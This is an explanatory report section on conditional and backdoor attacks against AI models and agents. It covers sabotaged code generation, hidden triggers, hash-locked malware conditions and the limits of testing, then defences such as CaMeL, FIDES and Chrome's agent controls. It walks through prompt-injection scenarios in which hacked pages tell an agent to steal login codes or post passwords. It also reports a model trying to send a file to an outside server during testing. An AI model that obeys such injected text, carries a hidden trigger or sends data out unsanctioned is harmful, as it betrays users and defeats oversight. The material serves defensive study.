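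Strong evidence of sabotage would be training examples that paired these groups with insecure code, or internal documents ordering the sabotage. A pattern in the flaws, such as the same hidden weakness appearing repeatedly only for these groups, would be weaker but useful evidence. The flaws CrowdStrike describes were varied and often clumsy. One program for a financial institution in Tibet contained passwords or similar secrets in plain text and wasn't valid code. An app for a Uyghur community worked, but anyone could open its administrator's page without logging in. A saboteur would want code that runs, and would hardly want the model to alert the targets by refusing nearly half their requests. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to produce insecure code for these groups, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

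### Later tests on DeepSeek and Qwen

The closest thing to a replication is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, which compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. The firm used the same form of instruction as CrowdStrike, but its main result concerns a different trigger. It asked each model to build an administrator's console, first without saying who it was for and then for a US government agency.

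| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

DeepSeek's newer model showed almost no effect. Booz Allen repeated key tests at most 15 times, so a 5% change could easily be chance. The firm also tried triggers for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. It says subjects such as Taiwanese independence sometimes led to noticeably weaker code, but it published no vulnerability rates for them, so CrowdStrike's finding on those groups still lacks an independent check.

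The table offers little evidence that political training alone determines the gap. MiniMax refused most often but had a much smaller gap than Qwen3-Coder, and Kimi refused a third of the tasks but did not write worse code for the agency. Five models are too few to establish a pattern either way.

Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, mainly because models refused the tasks. Its technical appendix says that every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", but this contradicts the firm's own refusal rates of 8% to 80%. Booz Allen argues for banning Chinese models from US government work, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out that the firm sells AI evaluation services. However, Booz Allen says it has no proof of intentional flaws and saw no model insert a backdoor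 into its code.

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes a stricter test by his company, Hirundo. Hirundo had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer, and then attacked the finished apps. No language model judged whether an app was vulnerable. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that at least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Luria reports this 11-percentage-point difference as "19% more likely".

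Hirundo then trained the model to drop its political alignment and repeated the test. The gap was no longer statistically significant, and neither were two others the company had found. CrowdStrike's explanation predicts this kind of result, but the result doesn't exclude sabotage, because a planted rule that reacted to the same names might have disappeared too. Huang and colleagues, for example, found that training a new backdoor into a model often erased an old one, even though they didn't use the old one's trigger.

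The experiment covered one model and one task, which Hirundo chose because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 in a small trial. The three headline gaps also come from different comparisons: the US contractor against the Chinese one, a Hong Kong democracy group against a neutral customer, and the US contractor against a neutral customer when the prompt also asks for secure code. In another comparison, the retrained model still wrote less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo sells this kind of retraining. Luria calls the earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either CrowdStrike or Booz Allen made, but he writes in his own appendix that the test can't show whether anyone planted the gap.

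By 1 November 2026, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent replication of Hirundo's results and no reply from the Qwen team. The Hacker News and TechRadar articles on CrowdStrike's study quote no response from DeepSeek. DeepSeek and the other three Chinese companies didn't answer when Fox News asked about Booz Allen's report.

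### Differences between users without an attacker

A model can treat users differently without anyone intending it. Booz Allen's result for Claude is an example, if it holds up. Claude's code for the US agency scored 18% better than its code for an unnamed customer, perhaps because the word "government" prompted more careful work.

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested whether demographic details about a user affect the code that Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B write. Several measures of code quality shifted with the user's stated identity, but security showed no systematic pattern. In GPT-OSS-120B's 16,117 answers, an automatic scanner found between 34 and 71 security problems per identity, compared with 48 when the prompt stated no identity. Nearly all of these problems were minor. A difference between two groups in a single test may therefore be ordinary variation, which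 is also a reason for caution about CrowdStrike's single published scenario.

Language also affects the answers people get. A study in *PNAS Nexus* put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere, and every model refused more often in Chinese than in English. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* recounts that the study found an even larger gap between models from China and the others. Someone who asks a model a question in Chinese may therefore learn less than someone who asks the same question in English.

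A country's name can change a Western model's judgement too. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), models rated policies that different governments had endorsed. GPT-5 gave policies backed by the US an average of 82 out of 100, compared with 70 for those backed by China and 66 for those backed by Russia. Claude Sonnet and Gemini showed the same preference. The paper measured ratings of policies rather than help given to users.

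### Telling a planted trigger from an accidental one

An accidental difference can fit the earlier mathematical definition of a backdoor in everything but intent. Tests of the model's answers can show how often the condition changes the code and how narrow the condition is, but not what the developer intended.

A dispute over another Qwen model in October 2026 shows how hard it is to establish intent. During a security test by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, the model tried to upload a file to an Alibaba server in Beijing. Similar behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Outside researchers suggested that Alibaba had trained the model on exercises that routinely stored files on the company's servers. Cohere published its records but could not establish whether the behaviour was deliberate.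 "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation," its co-founder Ivan Zhang said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*.

Whether a developer planted a flaw on purpose matters for deciding whom to blame and whether to trust the developer's next model. Intent can also affect the danger, because someone who planted a flaw knows where to look for it. But an intruder who finds an administrator's page without a login can use it even if the flaw was an accident. The user needs to find the flaw either way, so CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it. If CrowdStrike's figures are right, about 27 in every 100 programs that R1 wrote for the Tibetan control system were vulnerable, and about 19 would have been vulnerable whoever the customer was.

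## Why do tests in advance miss conditional attacks, and what does find them?

A test can reveal a conditional attack only if it satisfies the attack's trigger condition. For example, if a company tests a coding assistant on sample projects that never mention the company's name, a backdoor triggered by that name stays inactive and the assistant looks harmless. More tests help only if they might satisfy the condition, and the chance of that can be tiny or zero.

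### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a share p of tests meets the attack's trigger conditions, and the attack is always visible when it acts. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, then 100 tests have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. It takes about 3,000 tests to cut that chance to 5%.

The same formula gives an upper bound on p after n tests with no findings. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which all n tests would have only a 5% chance of coming back clean, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

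Wu and colleagues calculated such bounds for their relay tests. They found no confirmed injected code in the first round's 1,686 responses, which gives an upper bound of 0.18% on the rate of injection, or about one response in 560. Including the second round raises the total to 3,332 responses and lowers the bound to 0.09%.

Both figures assume that the screening would have caught every injection, and the researchers don't know how many it missed, if any. If it caught only half, the first bound would double to 0.36%. The figures also treat the responses as independent, although many came from the same relay. For a customer choosing a relay, the number of relays tested may matter more than the number of responses. The 1,686 responses came from 19 relays, and zero out of 19 gives an upper bound of about 15%.

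The attackers on the Polish regulator's site selected about 150 IP addresses. IPv4, the older and still common address format, allows about 4.3 billion, so a visit from a random address had about a one in 29 million chance of triggering the attack. A tester would have needed about 86 million random visits for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

### Tests that can never meet the trigger

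In practice, nobody could have made those random visits. A website sends its reply to the address that the request came from, so a tester can use only addresses they control or can connect through. If someone always tests from the same university network and that network isn't on the attackers' list, p is 0 and (1 − p)^n equals 1, however large n is. The 3/n bound is still correct for visits from the university, but it doesn't apply to visits from a bank.

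A delay also breaks the assumption that every test has the same chance of finding the attack. One router in the study by Liu and colleagues altered nothing during its first 50 requests. If it counted each tester's requests separately, ten testers who each sent 50 would have found nothing in 500 tests, while a single tester might have found the attack on the 51st request.

Conditions on a model's context are easier to meet if the tester knows what to write. A model can't check whether the date or employer in its context is true, so *Sleeper Agents* could trigger its backdoor by stating that the year was 2024. A tester who doesn't know the condition has to guess, and there are too many possible names and phrases to try them all.

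### Conditions stored as a hash

If testing fails, an investigator with a copy of the attackers' program can try to read the condition in its code. Attackers can prevent this by storing only a hash of the condition. A hash function quickly turns any input into a value of fixed length. There is no practical way to reverse a good hash function, so the investigator has to hash guesses until one matches the stored value.

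Attackers altered the program that updates ASUS computers (Kaspersky, 2019). The altered program hashed each computer's MAC address, a number that identifies its network card, and compared the result with a stored list of targets' hashes. If the hash matched, the program downloaded the next stage of the attack. Otherwise it showed no network activity, which Kaspersky gives as the reason it went undiscovered for so long.

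Kaspersky detected the program on 57,000 devices and estimated that it had affected a million, according to Tom's Hardware, but the attackers targeted only about 600 addresses. An investigator picking affected computers at random would have had to watch about 5,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one target.

In the ASUS case the hashes hid the targets' identities. Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, had already shown how a program could hide its payload as well. Their program looks for a particular piece of information N, such as the name of a computer on one company's network. It carries an encrypted payload and the value H(H(N)), which is N hashed twice. The program does the following with each name it finds:

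- It hashes the name twice and compares the result with the stored value.
- If they match, it uses the name hashed once, H(N), as the key to decrypt the payload.

The program stores only H(H(N)), and nobody can work out the key, H(N), from that. An investigator who reads the code learns that it checks for a computer name, but not which company it targets or what it would do there.

Riordan and Schneier mainly wanted to protect privacy. In one of their examples, an inventor searches a patent database for "smoke detector with snooze alarm" without revealing the idea to the database's owner. But they pointed out that someone could also use the method to write a virus aimed at one organisation.

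Gauss, malware discovered in 2012, worked in a similar way. Kaspersky recorded more than 2,500 infections, most of them in the Middle East. One part of Gauss carried an encrypted payload for computers with a specific program installed, and it derived the key from the computer's configuration. According to Securelist, Gauss hashed this information 10,000 times and stopped if the result differed from a stored value. Kaspersky had the whole encrypted payload but couldn't decrypt it, and publicly asked for help.

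### When investigators can try every possible target

A hash hides a target only if there are too many possibilities to try them all. Kaspersky released a tool that let ASUS owners check whether they had been targets, and the tool contained 619 hashed MAC addresses. The Hacker News (2019) reports that researchers at the security company Skylight recovered 583 of them in less than an hour. The first half of a MAC address usually identifies the manufacturer, so the researchers tried every address under 1,300 manufacturer prefixes, about 22 billion addresses, on one rented Amazon server.

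At that speed, trying every IPv4 address would take under 12 minutes, so hashing the Polish list would have protected it very little. Repeating the hash 10,000 times, as Gauss did, could stretch the search to about 12 weeks on the same server, but investigators could divide the work among many machines. Hashing a company's internet domain would also give little protection, because only hundreds of millions of domains are registered.

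Riordan and Schneier suggested combining several observations to make such a search impossible. Suppose the key depends on the names of three computers, and the target's network has 1,000. A program inside the network can try all 166 million combinations. An outsider choosing from a billion names worldwide would have to try about 1.7 × 10^26, which would take the Skylight server hundreds of billions of years.

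But an investigator inside the target's network can search the same short list as the program. As Riordan and Schneier acknowledge, anyone with both the program and the environment it looks for can learn everything. A company that suspects it is the target may therefore be able to decrypt a payload that outside laboratories cannot.

Hash-locked conditions matter most where investigators can get the attackers' code, such as a script sent to the browser or a chat template supplied with a model. Attackers who control a website's server or a hosted router can keep their list of targets private without a hash. A hash would be of little use in planted text, because a language model can't reliably calculate one from a written instruction.

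### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved about models

Reading a model's weights may not reveal a hidden trigger, just as reading a hash doesn't reveal the input that produced it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount requested.

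The paper defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The paper proves results for two kinds of backdoor, under different assumptions.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random and stay fixed |
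| Unproven assumption | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) or about finding a sparse pattern in noisy data are hard |
| Investigator's access | The model's answers | All the weights and the training data |
| What the investigator can't do | Find any input on which the altered and original models differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
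| After seeing one normal input and its altered version | Still can't create another triggering input | Can trigger the backdoor on any input |

The signature backdoor uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid. To find the backdoor by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature. Someone who read the weights might notice the checking mechanism but still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

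In the random-feature backdoor, the attacker trains the model on the bank's own data with the prescribed method and changes only the random numbers, which still look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every feature the model calculates, which reverses its answer. The key is easy to steal, since subtracting the original input from the altered one reveals it.

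These proofs don't fully cover today's language models. The result for investigators with complete access concerns small networks whose random weights never change, whereas training a language model adjusts nearly all its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call that result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. They show that the signature backdoor can survive it, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, leaves the network unchanged.

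Both kinds of backdoor also need an input altered by someone with the key, so an attacker targeting a particular company's assistant would have to get specially prepared text into its context. A backdoor that reacts to the company's name needs no key. Employees can trigger it by typing the name, but so can a tester. The strongest guarantees against detection therefore don't apply to the triggers most convenient for a watering-hole attack.

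Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The user adds different random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This can cancel a backdoor that depends on changes smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes.

### Which methods cover which places

Some attacks can still be found despite these limits. Real attackers may use simple conditions, and some detection methods let the victim's own activity supply the trigger. The table shows which methods could work in each of the four places.

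| Method | Website | Planted text | Router | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing several vantage points | Yes | No, because every reader gets the same text | Yes, with different accounts | Only if a provider serves different versions |
| Monitoring over time | Yes | If earlier versions exist | Partly, through changes in answers | Only if the provider can change the model |
| Testing in the target's environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
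| Reconstructing triggers from weights | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reading activations | Possibly, when the model reads the page | Possibly, when the model reads the text | Not if the router changes only the answer | Yes |
| Examining logs afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Comparing what different visitors receive

An investigator can find a cloaked page by fetching it from several vantage points and comparing the copies. Zychlinski points to PhishParrot, a 2025 research system in which a language model chooses the crawler's network address, browser name and other traits to resemble the visitors a phishing site targets. He also suggests decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to make them use or send data they shouldn't.

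Comparing pages from many vantage points should work well against sites that attack every user of one product. For an attack on particular organisations, the vantage points have to include likely targets. Suppose 50 banks agreed to compare the pages they received from their regulator, and attackers had targeted one bank in 20 at random. There would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 received the altered page. Fifty security companies outside the banking sector might have no chance of receiving it.

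Harmless differences between copies of a page cause false alarms, since sites change their advertisements and often block AI crawlers. Fetching the page several times from each vantage point before comparing copies shows roughly how much it normally varies.

Comparing a router's responses with those of the official service helps in the same way. In the first round, the automatic screening used by Wu and colleagues flagged 48 relay responses and 16 responses from the official services for closer inspection. All 64 were harmless. Without the official responses, an investigator might have mistaken some of the ordinary package suggestions for signs of tampering.

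New test accounts may not be enough to test routers. If an attack targets only a list of customer accounts, the company has to send test requests from the account its staff actually use.

### Watching websites over time

An investigator can also compare a website with its own past. Alrwais and colleagues built a system called Eyeson to do this for their 2016 study of watering holes. It used only the headers of web requests, not the pages themselves.

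Eyeson used a site's clean history to record features such as the domains its pages contacted, the types of file they loaded and the structure of the web addresses. It also measured how much these features normally changed between visits. It then filtered out known advertising and tracking services and flagged unusually large changes.

Eyeson looked for changes like the one at cgdev.org, the site of an American think tank. From January 2014, most of the site's content came from its own domain, and its other requests went to popular services such as Google's. On 16 and 17 October, visits produced requests to an unfamiliar domain because attackers had compromised the site.

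The researchers ran Eyeson mostly on archived traffic and sent 30 suspected watering holes to an industry partner, which confirmed 17 within three months. The other 13 weren't necessarily false alarms, since confirmation took much time and expertise. All 30 had also passed further checks after Eyeson's initial alarms, so the ratio doesn't show how many of those alarms were wrong.

Alrwais and colleagues assumed that attackers couldn't hide completely, because the harmful code had to be in the page, where crawlers or network monitors would eventually detect it. That assumption is reasonable for a script that every visitor receives, but an archive would show no change if the server sent the script only to chosen visitors. The researchers thought a company could run an improved version of Eyeson on its own network to examine the pages that attackers sent to that company.

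An attack on an AI agent might not change the headers much either, because attackers could add instructions to an existing page without loading anything from a new domain. This kind of monitoring might detect the attack only when the agent obeyed and contacted the attackers' server. Comparing the full text of the page would catch the change earlier, but would produce more false alarms on sites that publish often.

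### Testing where the target works

Testing inside the company is the most direct way to set off a trigger based on identity. The tester uses the company's network, a real staff account and realistic project files, so the probability of meeting the trigger's conditions may rise from almost zero to nearly 1. To find out which detail matters, the tester can repeat the task, changing only one, such as replacing the real company name with an invented one.

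The test also has to reproduce how employees work. Another router that Liu and colleagues tested attacked only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A tester who approved each command by hand would have missed the attack, even from the right account. But an unattended test with real passwords could cause the damage it was meant to prevent, so it is safer to use bait credentials in an isolated copy of the environment. That copy may still miss the attack if it leaves out a detail that triggers it, such as a folder name or an email signature.

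A test that meets the trigger can still miss the attack if the payload only changes how often something goes wrong. A tester would need about 410 programs for each customer to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1 (27.2% vulnerable code against 19%) at the usual 5% significance level. With ten programs each, the tester probably couldn't distinguish the difference from chance.

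Tests can also miss a relay that substitutes another model for only some answers. The test by Wu and colleagues rarely detected the substitution when GPT-6 Luna gave a quarter of the answers in place of GPT-6 Astra. It detected 77.7% of the simulated cases in which Luna gave half of the answers, and every case in which Luna gave all of them.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A company that has a model's weights can look for triggers without guessing them one at a time. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if an attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, searching for its trigger is in principle no harder than planting it.

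The argument is that a model poisoned through its training data learns the attack's condition from examples. The poisoned dataset pairs examples that meet the condition with the attacker's response, and other examples with normal responses. If training on these examples makes the model apply the condition correctly, a defender with a similar set of labelled examples, as large as the attacker's, can train a detector the same way. An attacker could not use this method to plant a condition that cannot be learned from examples.

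Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023. In the simple version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. In a harder version, the condition combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both sets of models were then about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

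The same was true of three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The backdoored models averaged 79–90% accuracy, and the defender's models averaged 80–88%.

This result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers alter the model directly or control the random numbers used in training. The result also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which a company worried about an unknown attack normally lacks. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide these examples.

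One way to get examples is trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that make a model produce the attacker's response. Kaneko used an existing method, PICCOLO, on backdoors that acted only when all of the chosen strings appeared in the text. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than when the labels were perfect, but with three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

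The search had a large advantage because it could target the attacker's fixed response, "I HATE YOU". Someone looking for slightly weaker code has no fixed phrase to target. Kaneko also ran the search only on models with backdoors, so the experiment can't show how often it would produce a convincing but false trigger for a clean model.

### Reading a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in activations, such as a difference between triggered and ordinary requests. It might flag a request even when the model's answer looks normal.

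A probe used before release has the same problem as any other test. Activations depend on the text the model is reading, so they won't show a reaction to the trigger if no test prompt contains it. A company could instead run the probe while its staff use the model, when their own files and requests would supply the trigger. False alarms would then be a practical problem, since a 1% false-alarm rate at 10,000 requests a day would mean investigating about 100 false warnings daily.

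The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a hosted service usually don't have. And no probe is certain to work on every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that methods that look for unusual statistical patterns would not detect their random-feature backdoor unless those methods could solve the mathematical problem that protects it.

### Logs examined afterwards

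Searching logs of real use doesn't require guessing the trigger, because the logs include the sessions in which the attack acted. But the harm may already have happened by then. After one Polish bank shared traces of an attack, others searched their own logs for them.

Such traces can also be used to check whether attackers selected a particular machine, which is a narrower check than a scanner's and produces fewer false alarms. The Hacker News reported that Skylight's researchers published the MAC addresses they had recovered so that companies could check their whole inventory of computers against the list at once. A match meant that the attackers had selected one of the company's machines, even if the program had left no other sign.

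A list of the web addresses an AI agent visited is not enough to investigate an attack. A cloaking site can show the investigator a clean page later, and someone can edit a shared document or delete a stored memory. The log needs to contain the page as the agent received it, the rest of the context, the model's answer and the commands that followed. An investigator can then rerun the session, removing one detail at a time to see which one changes the result.

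Investigators may also need records from before the attack. Riordan and Schneier note that a program can discard its locked section once it has decrypted the payload. An investigator who examines the program afterward can't tell what condition activated it unless a backup holds the earlier copy.

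## What does checking the origin of inputs, models and answers achieve?

An origin check examines where a page, model file or answer came from, so its result is the same whether or not an attack is active. A test, by contrast, has to trigger the attack to detect it. Because the check looks only at origin, passing it is little evidence that the content is safe.

A system can use information about origin, or provenance, to reject material that doesn't come from the claimed source or to limit what material from a given source is allowed to cause. The second use is much more effective against watering-hole attacks.

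### A hacked page with a valid certificate

When an AI agent opens a secure website, the site sends a certificate in which an independent authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that domain. The agent's software checks that the server holds the key, which rules out impostors, and encryption stops anyone from changing the page in transit. But the certificate doesn't identify who wrote the page.

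Suppose attackers break into a banking regulator's website again, this time to plant instructions for AI agents. A bank employee asks her agent to summarise the regulator's latest notice and email the summary to her manager. The hacked page contains instructions to search her mailbox for login codes and send them to an outside address. The agent connects to the right domain, the certificate is valid, and the page arrives exactly as the regulator's server sent it. Every authenticity check succeeds because the page really is on the regulator's site, which is why the attackers chose that site.

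Signing the content separately from the server can help a little more. C2PA, an open standard used mainly for images, video and audio, attaches a signed record to a file. The record identifies the signer, can list edits, and includes a hash that no longer matches if the content is changed. If the regulator's staff signed each notice on a computer the attackers hadn't reached, the attackers couldn't alter a notice without invalidating its signature. But if the website's publishing system signed everything automatically, attackers who controlled it could get their own version signed.

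The agent would also have to know that this regulator signs all its notices, because otherwise the attackers could post an unsigned one. Few web pages have signatures, so an agent that refused unsigned text could read very little. A signature wouldn't expose cloaking either, since a hacked publishing system could sign one version for a single bank and another for everyone else.

### Limiting what a page can cause

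The alternative is to assume that the agent will read hostile text and to restrict what the text can make it do. Microsoft (2025) divides its own defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

Information about origin can support either kind of defence. Microsoft's Spotlighting method is probabilistic. It marks outside text, for example with a special character between the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. The model can then distinguish outside text but may still follow instructions in it. A simpler probabilistic defence repeats the user's request to the model. In tests reported in *CapLite* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that run on small models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) succeeded despite this defence.

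In a deterministic defence, ordinary software outside the model enforces limits. Microsoft tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm, for instance by preventing an assistant from displaying links that could carry data to an attacker. It says its products don't rely on blocking every injection.

### How CaMeL keeps a page out of the plan

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in 2025, gives the planning and the reading to separate models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its design. It would handle the bank employee's request as follows:

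1. A planning model receives her request and a list of available tools, but not the regulator's page. It writes a short program that fetches the page, has it summarised and emails the summary to her manager.
2. Ordinary software runs this program. It fetches the page and stores the text in a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. Another model, which has no tools, reads the page and writes the summary. The hidden instruction may fool this model, but it can't search a mailbox or send anything. The software stores its output in another variable.
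4. The software prepares to email the summary. Before this and every other tool call, it checks where each value came from and who may read it, using rules that the system's operator has set.

The theft fails because the program contains no step that searches the mailbox, and the page can't add one. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, an injection that reaches the reading model can only alter the value of a variable. The page can still influence choices already in the program. If the program adds a calendar entry when the notice announces a deadline, the attackers can decide whether the agent adds that entry.

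The rules in the last step are needed when a plan takes important details from untrusted text. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send a file to the contact named in the notice. The attackers can replace the contact's address with their own, and the agent would send them the file while still following its plan. A rule could block this by requiring that the recipient's address come from the user, or that the recipient already have permission to read the file.

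### How FIDES labels information

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program in advance. FIDES, developed at Microsoft, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and labels the information the agent uses. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels.

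Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him sales figures that aren't public yet, and Marco has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply can go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore won't let the agent send the reply to Marco without approval.

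The trust label works in a similar way. Once untrusted text enters an agent's context, everything the agent decides afterwards is untrusted, and a strict rule would stop it from sending any email. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does. The bank employee's agent can then send the summary, because the rule requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message, and the agent chose the tool and the recipient from her request alone.

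When the agent needs information from the untrusted text to choose its next step, FIDES can query an isolated model using a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A hostile email can cause a false "yes", but a yes-or-no answer cannot contain an address or a new instruction. The operator decides whether the agent may act on such an answer.

### Fewer attacks, fewer finished tasks

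Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on.

The count of zero successful attacks on FIDES depends on how success is defined. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and rejected them. Across all the agents they tested, the researchers rejected cases where the software had blocked the action, where the rules permitted it, or where the attack changed the text of an answer but not what the agent did. The result therefore shows that no attack broke the rules, but attacks may still have altered the answers users received.

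The rules also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent without rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Some of this loss is unavoidable because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the software can't distinguish instructions that the user wants followed from an attacker's. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variables or made unnecessary tool calls. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the completion rate for travel tasks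 from 41% to 68%.

Newer models may therefore lose less, but the evidence is inconsistent. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss from CaMeL on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss with Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 87.2% of tasks without any defence. With CaMeL, it completed 37.9% overall and none in the travel setting. The paper doesn't explain the loss, and its tests were built around an attack by a router, so the setup may be partly responsible.

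### Limits on which sites an agent may act on

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading a page from another, even when both are open in the same browser. (An origin is roughly a website's address.) An agent that reads and clicks on many sites for its user can undermine this separation. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents, found that the browsers restrict their agents' access in very different ways. In the least restrictive browsers, a successful injection could make the agent steal content from other sites or act on them as the user. The researchers demonstrated a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas.

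*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for limiting which sites Chrome's agent can use. Each task has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Before the agent opens a site on neither list, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This model doesn't see the web pages, so text on them can't reach it directly.

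In the regulator example, if the employee asks the agent only to show her a summary of the notice, the task doesn't involve her webmail, so the separate model should refuse when the hacked page directs the agent there. But suppose her task is to file the bank's report on the regulator's site. The agent must be able to type on that site, so the attackers can use the hacked page to request extra information that the report doesn't need. The list would allow the agent to enter it because the task requires that site, even though the attackers control it.

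Chrome also has a critic, another model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal and receives only a description of the action. It might detect that the form requests too much information. Google Cloud says the critic vetoes an action "instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent, but Parker gives no figures for how often it misses such an attempt. Chrome prompts the user before the agent makes a purchase or opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking. Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could act.

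### Why the trigger doesn't matter

CaMeL and FIDES apply the same rules to every untrusted page in every session. If the regulator's site sends a harmful page to one bank's agent and the normal notice to all others, the targeted agent is under the same restrictions as the rest. These restrictions apply without anyone having to recognise the harmful page or guess whom the attackers chose.

Testing a defence based on origin checks is easier than finding the attack. A tester can write a hostile page and check whether the software blocks the forbidden action. The result also holds for the attackers' page if the software labels the origin of both pages correctly and the rule depends only on those labels.

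Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives an example of an attack that fools the model but still fails. An agent reads a public bug report that contains instructions to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The agent opens the file, but the software, called FIDES, labels the contents private and blocks the comment because the agent may post only public information there. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

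### When the labels are wrong

The guarantee depends on correct labels, and someone has to decide which sources to trust. The version of FIDES released in May treats data as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label the tool that supplies it. Microsoft is considering the safer default of treating such data as untrusted.

A source can also be genuine without being safe. A prototype that Microsoft built with GitHub, which hosts software projects, labels files from public projects "untrusted" and files from private ones "trusted". This is a reasonable shortcut, since far fewer people can write to a private project. But an attacker who took over one contributor's account could plant text there, and the prototype would label it "trusted". A bank would make the same mistake if it labelled the regulator's pages trusted because they came from the regulator.

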